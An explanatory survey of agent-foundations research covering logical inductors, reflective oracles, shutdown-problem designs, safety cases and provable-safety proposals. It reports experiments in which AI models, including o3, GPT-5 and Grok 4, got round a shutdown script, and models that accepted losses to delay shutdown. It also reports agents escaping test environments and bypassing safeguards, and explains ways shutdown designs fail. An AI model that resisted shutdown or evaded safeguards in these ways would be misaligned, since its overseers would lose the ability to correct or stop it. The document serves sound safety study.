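Suppose the price of φ is $0.45 and the price of "not φ" is $0.40. A trader can buy one share of each for $0.85. Exactly one of them is true, so the pair is worth $1 whatever the theorem prover eventually finds, and the trader makes a safe profit of $0.15. If the reasoner repeats this mistake every day, the trader makes $15 in 100 days, and the profit keeps growing without limit. If the two prices add up to more than $1, the trader can sell both shares instead.

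A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A trader that keeps doubling its bets doesn't exploit the market in this sense, because its possible losses have no limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit it. The limit on the traders' computing power matters because a trader that could instantly tell which statements were provable would beat any computable market.

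Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one, limiting how much each can lose. Each day, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

### What a logical inductor learns

All the main properties follow from the fact that no efficient trader can exploit the market. For example, each price must settle down in the long run. If the price of φ kept moving between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could make $0.20 each time by buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove the following:

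- In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, and every provable statement has a price of 1. A statement that the theorem prover can neither prove nor refute gets a price strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a program can quickly write out a series of provable statements, the inductor learns to give the nth one a price near 1 by day n, even if its proof takes far longer to find.
- If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10% for large n. The inductor can revise this once the theorem prover has calculated the digit.
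- Given enough time to think, the inductor predicts sequences of observations at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor.

The inductor can also reason about its own prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below $0.50". If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and underpriced; otherwise it is false and overpriced. The inductor learns to price such sentences very close to $0.50. Traders can't exploit the remaining mispricing because their orders must change continuously with the price, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly $0.50.

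Logical inductors also trust their later beliefs. For a later day m and a probability p, they satisfy roughly

Pₙ(φ and Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p × Pₙ(Pₘ(φ) > p),

and the approximation improves as n grows. For example, suppose the inductor thinks there is a 50% chance that its price for φ will later be above 0.8. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.4 to φ being true and the price being above 0.8. In other words, if it learned that it would later be more than 80% confident in φ, it would already be at least about 80% confident. The robot at the reactor wanted to trust its successor's proofs in a similar way. The inductor can do this because it needs only approximate probabilities, and doesn't have to prove that its later beliefs are correct. But the theorem is about later beliefs of the same algorithm, so it doesn't cover a successor with a new design.

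The guarantees also apply only in the long run. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still meet the definition. The known bounds on how quickly it learns are poor, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It doesn't choose actions, or even decide which statements to think about next. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, adds that the way it updates its beliefs isn't very transparent.

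### Reflective oracles

A logical inductor eventually outperforms reasoners with less computing power, but agents that compete with equals can have trouble modelling them. AIXI, for example, has no hypothesis that contains another AIXI. Giving AIXI an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can, doesn't solve this, because the best predictor for environments that use the oracle would need a stronger oracle, and so on.

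Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced, solve this problem by sometimes answering at random. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines them precisely. One can ask the oracle whether a program, which may itself use the oracle, will output 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

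Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so that any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2, and if it answers yes half the time, the program does output 1 with probability 1/2.

This also lets two players reason about each other. In matching pennies, Alice wins if two coins show the same side, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to choose heads, and then makes the best reply. If Alice were more likely to choose heads, Bob would always choose tails, so Alice would always choose tails too, which is a contradiction. Assuming that she is more likely to choose tails leads to a similar contradiction. Both must therefore choose heads half the time. This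 is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) extended this to agents that learn over many rounds. They constructed a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents whose beliefs cover the whole class. A Bayesian agent can therefore consider the possibility that its opponent reasons as it does. This avoids the problem that Kosoy and Pathak described, in which each player's strategy falls outside the class that the other considers. Agents that start out not knowing their environment will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling.

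No program can fully compute a reflective oracle. But some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its estimate of each answer and the estimates will converge on the right one, though there is no guarantee of how close the current estimate is. These results show that equally powerful agents can have consistent beliefs about one another, but they don't give a practical way to calculate those beliefs.

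Kusum uses a predictor constructed by Wyeth and colleagues to study patterns that cover only part of the data. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original method can fail to learn the repeats. The new predictor learns them because its hypotheses can use its own predictions. One hypothesis predicts a repeat at every second bit and copies the predictor everywhere else. If describing this hypothesis takes 100 bits, the predictor's total surprise at the repeated bits, measured in natural logarithms, cannot exceed about 69 plus a constant. The predictor therefore eventually assigns the repeats probabilities close to 1, although it may never learn to predict the other bits. Infra-Bayesianism handles such partial patterns with sets of probability distributions, while Kusum's predictor needs only one distribution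 but relies on the oracle.

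## Designing an agent that accepts being shut down

Most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that keeps running, so a capable agent may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that pursues its goal competently and still lets people stop it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use it as a small test case for the wider aim of building systems that cooperate with correction. For an agent with a shutdown button, their requirements are roughly these:

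1. It shuts down when people press the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, including by deceiving people.
3. It keeps the button working, or at least tells people when it breaks.
4. Any agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Some AI models have already resisted shutdown in experiments. In one, discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

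Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear instructions caused much of the behaviour, and notes that the models had no chance to do serious harm. Thorstad also rejects Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits it, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. These are good reasons not to assume that every capable AI will resist shutdown. But a prompt that works on three models might not work on the next, so some researchers look for goals that would give an agent no reason to resist.

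### Utility indifference

Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to an agent and shutting down is worth 4. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that people will press its shutdown button. It could lower this to 10% by blocking the button, but the effort would reduce the value of carrying on to 9. Blocking raises its expected utility from 7 to 8.5, so it blocks the button.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) considers a similar case, in which a person guards an AI with explosives and a capable AI would try to take control of the detonator. The paper proposes adding a correction to the value of shutting down, so that the total always equals the value the agent expects from carrying on. In the button example, the correction is 6, or 5 if the agent blocks the button.

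| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility without the correction | Expected utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the button alone | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 10 |
| block the button | 10% | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 | 9 |

The agent now leaves the button alone. It also shuts down after a press, because the correction is the same whatever it does next. The correction has to be the right size. If it were 11, shutting down would be worth 15, and the agent might do something alarming to make people press the button.

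However, the correction also compensates the agent for a button that doesn't work. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them stop when someone presses the button would lower its utility by 0.1. If they don't stop, shutting down is worth −100 instead of 4. The correction then rises to 110, so the agent still expects 10. Making the machines stop would leave it with 9.9, so it writes software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will choose this however little it gains and however bad the failed shutdown.

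The agent may also find a stranger way to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose its goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, the expected value is 5. But it could first build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so carrying on is worth 10, and the correction makes shutting down worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people would shut it down.

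Utility indifference therefore meets the first requirement and, in a sense, the fifth. It removes the simplest reasons for the agent to influence whether the button is pressed, but not all of them. It also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working or to build obedient successors. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a safety layer and proves that agents with it have an incentive to protect its key parts, at least in a large set of worlds without hostile forces.

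### Deferring to people who may know better

An agent might also accept shutdown because it thinks people know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether it goes ahead.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good, waiting for them to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they will switch the robot off if the plan is bad. The robot therefore waits and has a reason to keep the switch working.

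People make mistakes, though. If the person decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, and the robot still waits. At 50% it is worth only 1, so the robot acts. With equal stakes like these, waiting beats acting only if the person's error rate is below the probability that the plan is bad. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will therefore ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) studies a version where each side sees only part of the situation. In that version, giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because the person learns something from the robot's waiting.

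Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection, that the agent may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose its designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies them, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

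Thorstad argues that an agent doesn't need perfect goals to defer to people. On this view, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and an agent with some concern for people should take it seriously. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog doesn't always do what its owner wants, but it won't harm its owner. This is a reasonable reply if training has given the agent that much concern for people. But people would most need the shutdown button if training had failed to do so, and the reply doesn't help in that case.

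The approach is also hard to test. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of shutdown proposal that researchers have tested experimentally, and the off-switch game isn't one of them.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a safeguard for agents whose other goals may be wrong. The agent can have preferences between futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but not between futures in which it shuts down at different times. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always chooses that option and has no preference if it chooses at random.

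Thornley argues that such an agent would be neutral, meaning that it would never give anything up to change the probabilities of different shutdown times. In practice, every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. The agent then behaves like someone who wins a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by a wheel, and has no preference between the flavours. That person won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. The agent would choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it only if each action led to a definite shutdown time.

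In one example, the agent cares only about making paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each shutdown time, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip in both cases. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists if, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for each shutdown time and better for at least one. This condition should nearly always hold, because resisting takes resources that the agent could use for its goals.

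There are some exceptions. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the button because that happened to be the best site, so Thornley recommends several independent ways to shut it down. It might also manage the news if it could commit itself in advance with almost no sacrifice. But hiding such a commitment would usually require a further sacrifice, which a neutral agent won't make just to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing the commitment.

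By definition, a neutral agent won't use resources to delay shutdown, but this also means it won't use them to repair a broken shutdown button. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee that the agent's successors will be neutral. Exact copies will be, and Thornley argues that it would be hard for the agent to build capable successors that aren't. The proposal also relies on the agent keeping gaps in its preferences, but Wentworth and Lorell think it would have a reason to fill them.

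### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents would be less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life, or press a button that gives it a longer life in which it can collect 1,000. An agent trained to have no preference between the two presses the button half the time and averages about 500 coins, whereas an ordinary agent gets 1,000. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will be richer for not paying whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely.

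In reply to this kind of objection, Thornley argues that the reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers to stay out of jail. A neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer life, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. It can also make long-term investments, because it gives weight to what happens if shutdown comes late. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any given moment.

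But the agent's owner may still lose out, as one of Thornley's examples shows. An agent can earn its owner $1 by working legally or $2 by stealing, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals, so the owner would get $100 on average from working and $3 from stealing. The neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in an extra dollar whether shutdown comes early or late.

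Thornley points out that people could then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid crime. They could repeat this as often as necessary, so only the neutrality would have to be right the first time. This is an advantage over designs in which a flawed agent resists correction. The approach works as long as the reckless action does no permanent damage before anyone can intervene.

### Training language models to be neutral

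Cullen and colleagues trained agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same shutdown time, which encourages it to vary its choice. In simple simulated grids, these agents collected 11% to 17% more of the available coins for a given shutdown time than conventionally trained agents. The first version of the paper, in April 2026, also reported near-perfect neutrality in a language model. In October, Cullen and colleagues announced that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results, and they repeated the experiments with larger models and the options in random order.

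In a typical training question, a model could shut down early and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or shut down late and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. After training, the models mostly split their choices between the 5 and the 9 and almost never chose the worse analysis for either shutdown time.

The researchers then tested whether the models would accept a lower score at each shutdown time to make a late shutdown more likely, a choice they had not been trained on. In one question, a model has a 35% chance of a late shutdown and can raise this to 75% by writing a script. Writing the script takes time, so the model's work would score 1 instead of 3 after an early shutdown, and 7 instead of 9 after a late one. The expected score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent would always refuse. The table shows the share of answers in which the models accepted, including on a second test where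 the expected gain was always small.

| Model | Main test, conventional training | Main test, neutrality training | Small gains, conventional training | Small gains, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training changed the models' behaviour in the predicted direction, but all four still accepted a loss to delay shutdown in at least about two-thirds of cases on the main test. Added randomness alone doesn't seem to explain the change, because it would pull the rates towards 50% but not below it. The models also took the action at least 94% of the time when it improved their score for a given shutdown time. These were small models answering written questions, and the researchers plan to test agents that carry out tasks on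 computers.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five objectives and weights them so that the task can never outweigh safety. The setting is a one-round off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages. Here is one set of weights that meets Nayebi's conditions, if the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the mildest side effect that counts has a penalty of 0.5:

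| Objective | Possible scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| wait for the person's decision | −1 or 1 | 400 |
| keep the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 300 |
| send only true messages | −1 or 1 | 200 |
| avoid side effects that close off future options | −1 to 0 | 100 |
| do the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

Waiting instead of acting at once gains the assistant 800 points. Lying, side effects and the task could together change the total by at most 400 + 100 + 20 = 520, so acting at once always scores lower. Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and then does the task as well as it can. Unlike the robot in the original game, this assistant waits no matter how confident it is or how often the person is wrong.

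An agent whose largest reward is for waiting can be expected to wait, so Nayebi's result is more informative about agents that have learned their objectives imperfectly. For these agents, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the errors in the learned objectives and in planning. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the score for waiting shifts the total by 4 points, which makes the bound about 65% even if everything else is perfect. The true probability could be much lower, but guaranteeing less than 1% would require the score to be accurate to within about 0.00015 in every possible situation.

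A second theorem extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. Nayebi also proves some limits. An obedient agent can still do more harm than good, unless a vigilant person switches it off whenever its plan looks worse than stopping. If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general method can determine whether the rewritten agent will ever disobey, for the same reason that no program can solve Turing's halting problem. Its behaviour can feasibly be checked only over a limited number of steps.

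Soares and colleagues had objected to adding penalties for deception, because an agent that still gains from misleading people will look for ways the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi's ranking partly addresses this objection, since no gain on the task can outweigh a recognised lie. But an assistant could still mislead someone by choosing which truths to tell, or exploit a gap in what it has learned to count as lying. Nayebi accepts that the remaining problem is to train and evaluate the five objectives well enough.

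The designs compare as follows on the requirements that go beyond doing the task:

| | Utility indifference | Off-switch game | Neutral agents | Ranked objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when told | yes | yes, if it has chosen to wait | yes, if resisting is costly | yes |
| Doesn't influence the instruction | not if it can manage the news | only while it trusts the person's judgement | won't pay to, with rare exceptions | never lies, but may select truths |
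| Keeps the switch working | no | while it expects to learn from the person | won't pay to break or repair it | yes |
| Passes this on to successors | no | not covered | exact copies only | yes, within the error bound |
| Tests on trained systems | none | none | small agents and language models | none |

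## Whether theorems give confidence in a trained AI system

A theorem about agents covers a real AI system only if the system fits the theorem's definitions and assumptions. To get from the theorem to a justified claim about the system, people need four things:

1. The definitions capture what they care about.
2. The system and its surroundings meet the assumptions.
3. Somebody can check that they do.
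4. The resulting bound is tight enough to be useful.

### One theorem in a warehouse

Suppose a company wants to know whether its warehouse robot understands which actions could injure people. It hopes to use the 2025 theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues, which lets an observer recover a world model from the choices of an agent that succeeds at enough long goals.

The theorem defines a world model as the probability of each result of each action. If the recovered model gives a high probability that a shelf will fall when the robot turns quickly, the company learns that the robot can foresee the accident. The company also cares whether the robot would avoid the accident, but it doesn't learn this from the model, because the observer supplies all the goals in the theorem.

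The theorem assumes that the rules never change, that the robot can see its whole environment, and that it can get from any state to any other. The warehouse fits these assumptions badly. People rearrange the shelves, and the robot can't see behind boxes. The last assumption causes the most trouble for safety, because if a shelf kills someone, the robot can't return to the state before the accident. The theorem therefore doesn't cover environments where accidents can be permanent, and concern about such accidents led many researchers to theory in the first place.

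Checking the robot's success would also be hard. Even in a world with 20 states, there are about 10 trillion goals of the form "reach these ten states in this order". The robot has to meet the standard on all of them, but testers can only try a sample. They also need to know the best achievable success rate for each goal, which takes an accurate model of the warehouse to work out. Nayebi's version of the theorem needs only average success, which testers can estimate from a sample, but they still need something to compare it with.

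Finally, the bound is loose unless the goals are very long. If an accident has a probability of 1 in 1,000, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 in 10,000 requires goals of about 200,000 steps, even if the robot never falls short.

So the argument fails at its assumptions, and there is no need to calculate the bound. The company could still use the method as an experimental tool, since a simplified version worked on simulated agents that sometimes failed completely. It could try the method on robots in surroundings it understands well and check how accurate the recovered models are, but its confidence would then come mainly from those trials.

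### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation organise arguments of this kind into safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Stronger claims about a system need stronger evidence. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose AI agent handles donor records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. The charity could claim that it saw no leaks, that the agent passed the tests, that the agent won't leak anything in use, or that the agent can't leak anything. Telling the agent to keep the records confidential doesn't justify saying it can't leak them, because the instruction is just more text for the model to respond to. Removing the agent's access to the records would justify a much stronger claim, and the charity wouldn't need a theory of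 agency to do that.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that engineers who apply such methods to advanced AI run into the unsolved scientific problems that agent foundations researchers study. Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, explains that engineers begin by drawing a system boundary between the parts they are responsible for and the environment. They will overlook some risks if the boundary is too small, and will have to answer for things they can't control if it is too large. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering only its intended use.

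For a self-driving car, the boundary might include the car and its software, and the conditions might be dry motorways in daylight. The boundary is much less clear for a capable coding agent, which might write a script that keeps running after its session ends, start copies of itself, or persuade an employee to do something for it. If the script is part of the system, the system can grow in ways its designers never approved. If the script is part of the environment, the agent is changing the conditions under which they judged it safe. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames can describe either boundary, but they don't determine which to use.

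It is also harder to keep an AI agent within its operating conditions than to keep a car on the motorway, because the agent may look for ways out. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. Engineers usually treat deliberate attacks separately from intended use, but they can't separate the two if the system itself may work against its operators.

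Defining harm is difficult too. The committee lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in AI regulation. For the charity, "no donor's address leaves the database" is a workable definition. For an agent that runs a whole organisation, designers would need to specify which of its many effects on people count as harm, and a capable agent might find effects they had left out. Long's argument is therefore much more convincing for general and capable systems than for narrow ones, where engineers can often rely on permissions and physical limits.

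### Proving that an AI's plans are safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed building AI systems together with three things needed to check them: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in that model.

For example, an AI might propose a schedule for a power grid. The model would describe the power lines and the likely demand, and the specification might limit the chance of an overload to one in a million. The AI would have to supply a proof that its schedule stays within the limit. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the verifier could be a simple program. People wouldn't have to understand the AI or know its goals, which avoids most of the problems of defining agency.

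They would have to trust the model, however. The proof shows that the schedule is safe in the model, but the real grid may contain a faulty switch that the model leaves out. Giving ranges instead of exact probabilities would help, as it does in infra-Bayesianism, but the true probabilities must still lie within the ranges. Engineers have good models of power lines, but nobody has a comparable model of how a country would respond to a new policy, so the approach offers much less if the AI's task is to advise a government. The specification raises the same problem of defining harm.

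Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British government research agency ARIA. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* says the original plan was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields. The programme changed direction in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so it made more sense to expand the programme's mathematical tools than to fund specialised AI systems to use them.

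The programme now concentrates on these tools and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The agency cancelled the part meant to produce a general-purpose workflow, and Nora Ammann took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and faster progress in AI isn't evidence that the approach was wrong. Cybersecurity is also a sensible place to try the approach. A program's code largely determines its behaviour, so a model of a program can be much more accurate than a model of a hospital or a city.

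### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead want to train an AI that can predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. When asked a question, the predictor should give each answer the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data would give it, regardless of what effect its report will have.

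Developers would have to rewrite the training data so that, for example, a company's statement that its drug is safe becomes a record that the company said so. The predictor must then account for the statement, and one possible explanation is that the drug really is safe. Users can therefore ask about the drug itself, rather than what someone would say about it. Bengio and colleagues hope this will also stop the predictor from adopting goals found in human writing, since it treats those goals as facts about the writers.

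Developers must also never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance, and illustrate it with a number that moves one step up or down each turn. If the predictor publishes a chance of "up" between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of "up" whenever the number was below 10, and a 75% chance of "down" whenever it was above.

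Nothing in the data favours up over down, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image situations alike. If it forecasts a 75% chance of "up" when the number is 3, it must forecast a 75% chance of "down" when the number is −3. It therefore can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point, but it could steer it to 0, because that pattern stays the same when up and down are swapped along with the number's sign. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave for later work.

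A separate program, the guardrail, releases or withholds each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the probability of the harm is 1% when the answer is withheld and 2% when it is released, the log-odds rise by 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the answer.

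Small increases can still add up. A hundred answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.05 would all pass, but together they could raise the risk from 1% to 60%. So Bengio and colleagues also set a limit for the whole deployment, and they call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would exceed that limit.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem sorts all possible predictors into groups by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when developers choose a network's initial weights at random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. Then, at every stage of training,

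P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

The inequality is easy to prove. Training raises the dangerous share of each group to at most C × R, so the share across all groups can't be higher than that either. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and for this Bengio and colleagues rely on less formal arguments.

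They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor had to underestimate the danger in 30 particular answers, with an independent 50% chance of doing so in each. Only about one predictor in a billion would make all 30 errors. But a neural network's errors are often related, and a single misconception about a dangerous chemical could affect every answer about it. We also can't estimate R by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones, because R has to hold among very accurate predictors too, and a random network is almost never accurate.

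They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for being dangerous. This is a good reason to prefer their method to one that rewards an AI for its effects on the world. But training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared a feature that improved accuracy. The theorem assumes a limit on how much this can happen.

Some other assumptions are also hard to check. Bengio and colleagues say consequence-invariance would be difficult to certify from a system's behaviour, although they think developers could design a training objective that has it. They specify what data preparation must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also define danger by what the ideal Bayesian reasoner would expect, so the guarantee doesn't cover a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

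The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by limited data, or AI agents that people build around the predictor. It assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be wrong if a doctor needs the answer in an emergency. Designers still have to specify the harm, but they don't need a perfect definition, because the guardrail uses it only to block answers and the predictor is not trained to optimise for it.

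### Cryptography as a model

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, hopes to do for AI safety what modern cryptography did for secret messages. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to start the institute.

Early cryptographers invented ciphers, saw people break them and patched them. In the 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali helped change this by defining what it means for encryption to be secure. Roughly, an attacker chooses two messages and receives one of them in encrypted form. The encryption is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can identify the message noticeably more than half the time. This definition doesn't specify a method of attack, so it covers methods nobody has thought of yet.

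The comparison with cryptography supports the hope that people can make a vague idea exact and then build something that satisfies it. But cryptographers write their own encryption programs, and can prove that a program is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard. Developers don't write the billions of weights in a neural network, so they can't prove much about its behaviour in this way. Proof looks more promising for the systems around a network, such as a program that checks its work. Verification and delegation are among the directions RESI is considering.

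RESI also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems. Suppose one AI agent can read private files but can't send messages, while another can send messages but can't read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can if the first passes the file's contents to the second. Cryptographers have studied similar problems for decades. RESI had not yet chosen the topics for its working groups when it set out these plans, so it is too early to judge the approach by its results.

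### Whether the theory needs experiments

Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would help with the current work in agent foundations. In Altair's view, people already have enough information about agents from a lifetime among them, but don't understand it. Archimedes probably couldn't have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life pointed him towards computing machines. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have, without knowing anything about transistors.

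A critic in the discussion under Altair's essay answers that for every mathematical model that describes the world, there are many similar ones that don't. We remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Experiments also show when a correct theorem matters, since a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use if its constants are huge. The critic thinks researchers do lack important information about how far real AI systems behave like agents.

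Another commenter, aysja, defends the theorists with examples such as Turing machines, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an "aperiodic crystal". The commenter adds that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replies that such theories succeeded because scientists then tested and corrected them.

Relativity fits the critic's account fairly well. Einstein relied heavily on thought experiments, but he could also check general relativity against a known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers tested it again during the eclipse of 1919. Turing's definition is a better example for the defenders, because its agreement with rival definitions gave mathematicians confidence in it without any measurements. Agent foundations doesn't yet have that kind of agreement. Its definitions of optimisation classify balls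 and trees differently, and its tests for agency classify thermostats differently.

The argument also depends on whether simple mathematical laws can describe intelligence. In *Realism about rationality*, Ngo (2018) connected his doubts about agent foundations to his doubts about a mindset he thought was common in the rationalist community, a largely online movement of people interested in reasoning better. A defender of the search for simple laws pointed out that the people who expected planets to follow a mathematical rule were right, even though they began with the wrong one. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that people who study what makes us happy, or why new companies succeed, might write ever more elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

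In a comment on Altair's essay, Ngo writes that he now largely accepts the view he once criticised, and thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, is less sure, and suggests that agents may be more like the subjects of complex systems research, where theory often has to follow observation. For example, biologists first noticed that an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy, and theorists later derived this from how bodies distribute resources.

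Nate Showell compares agent foundations to string theory because he thinks it makes no testable predictions about current systems. Altair replies that he wants to make such predictions but doesn't have a theory ready to test. By August 2025 he had been working on one for just over three years and thought it might take a few more. They disagree more about how long researchers can safely work without testing a theory than about whether to test it.

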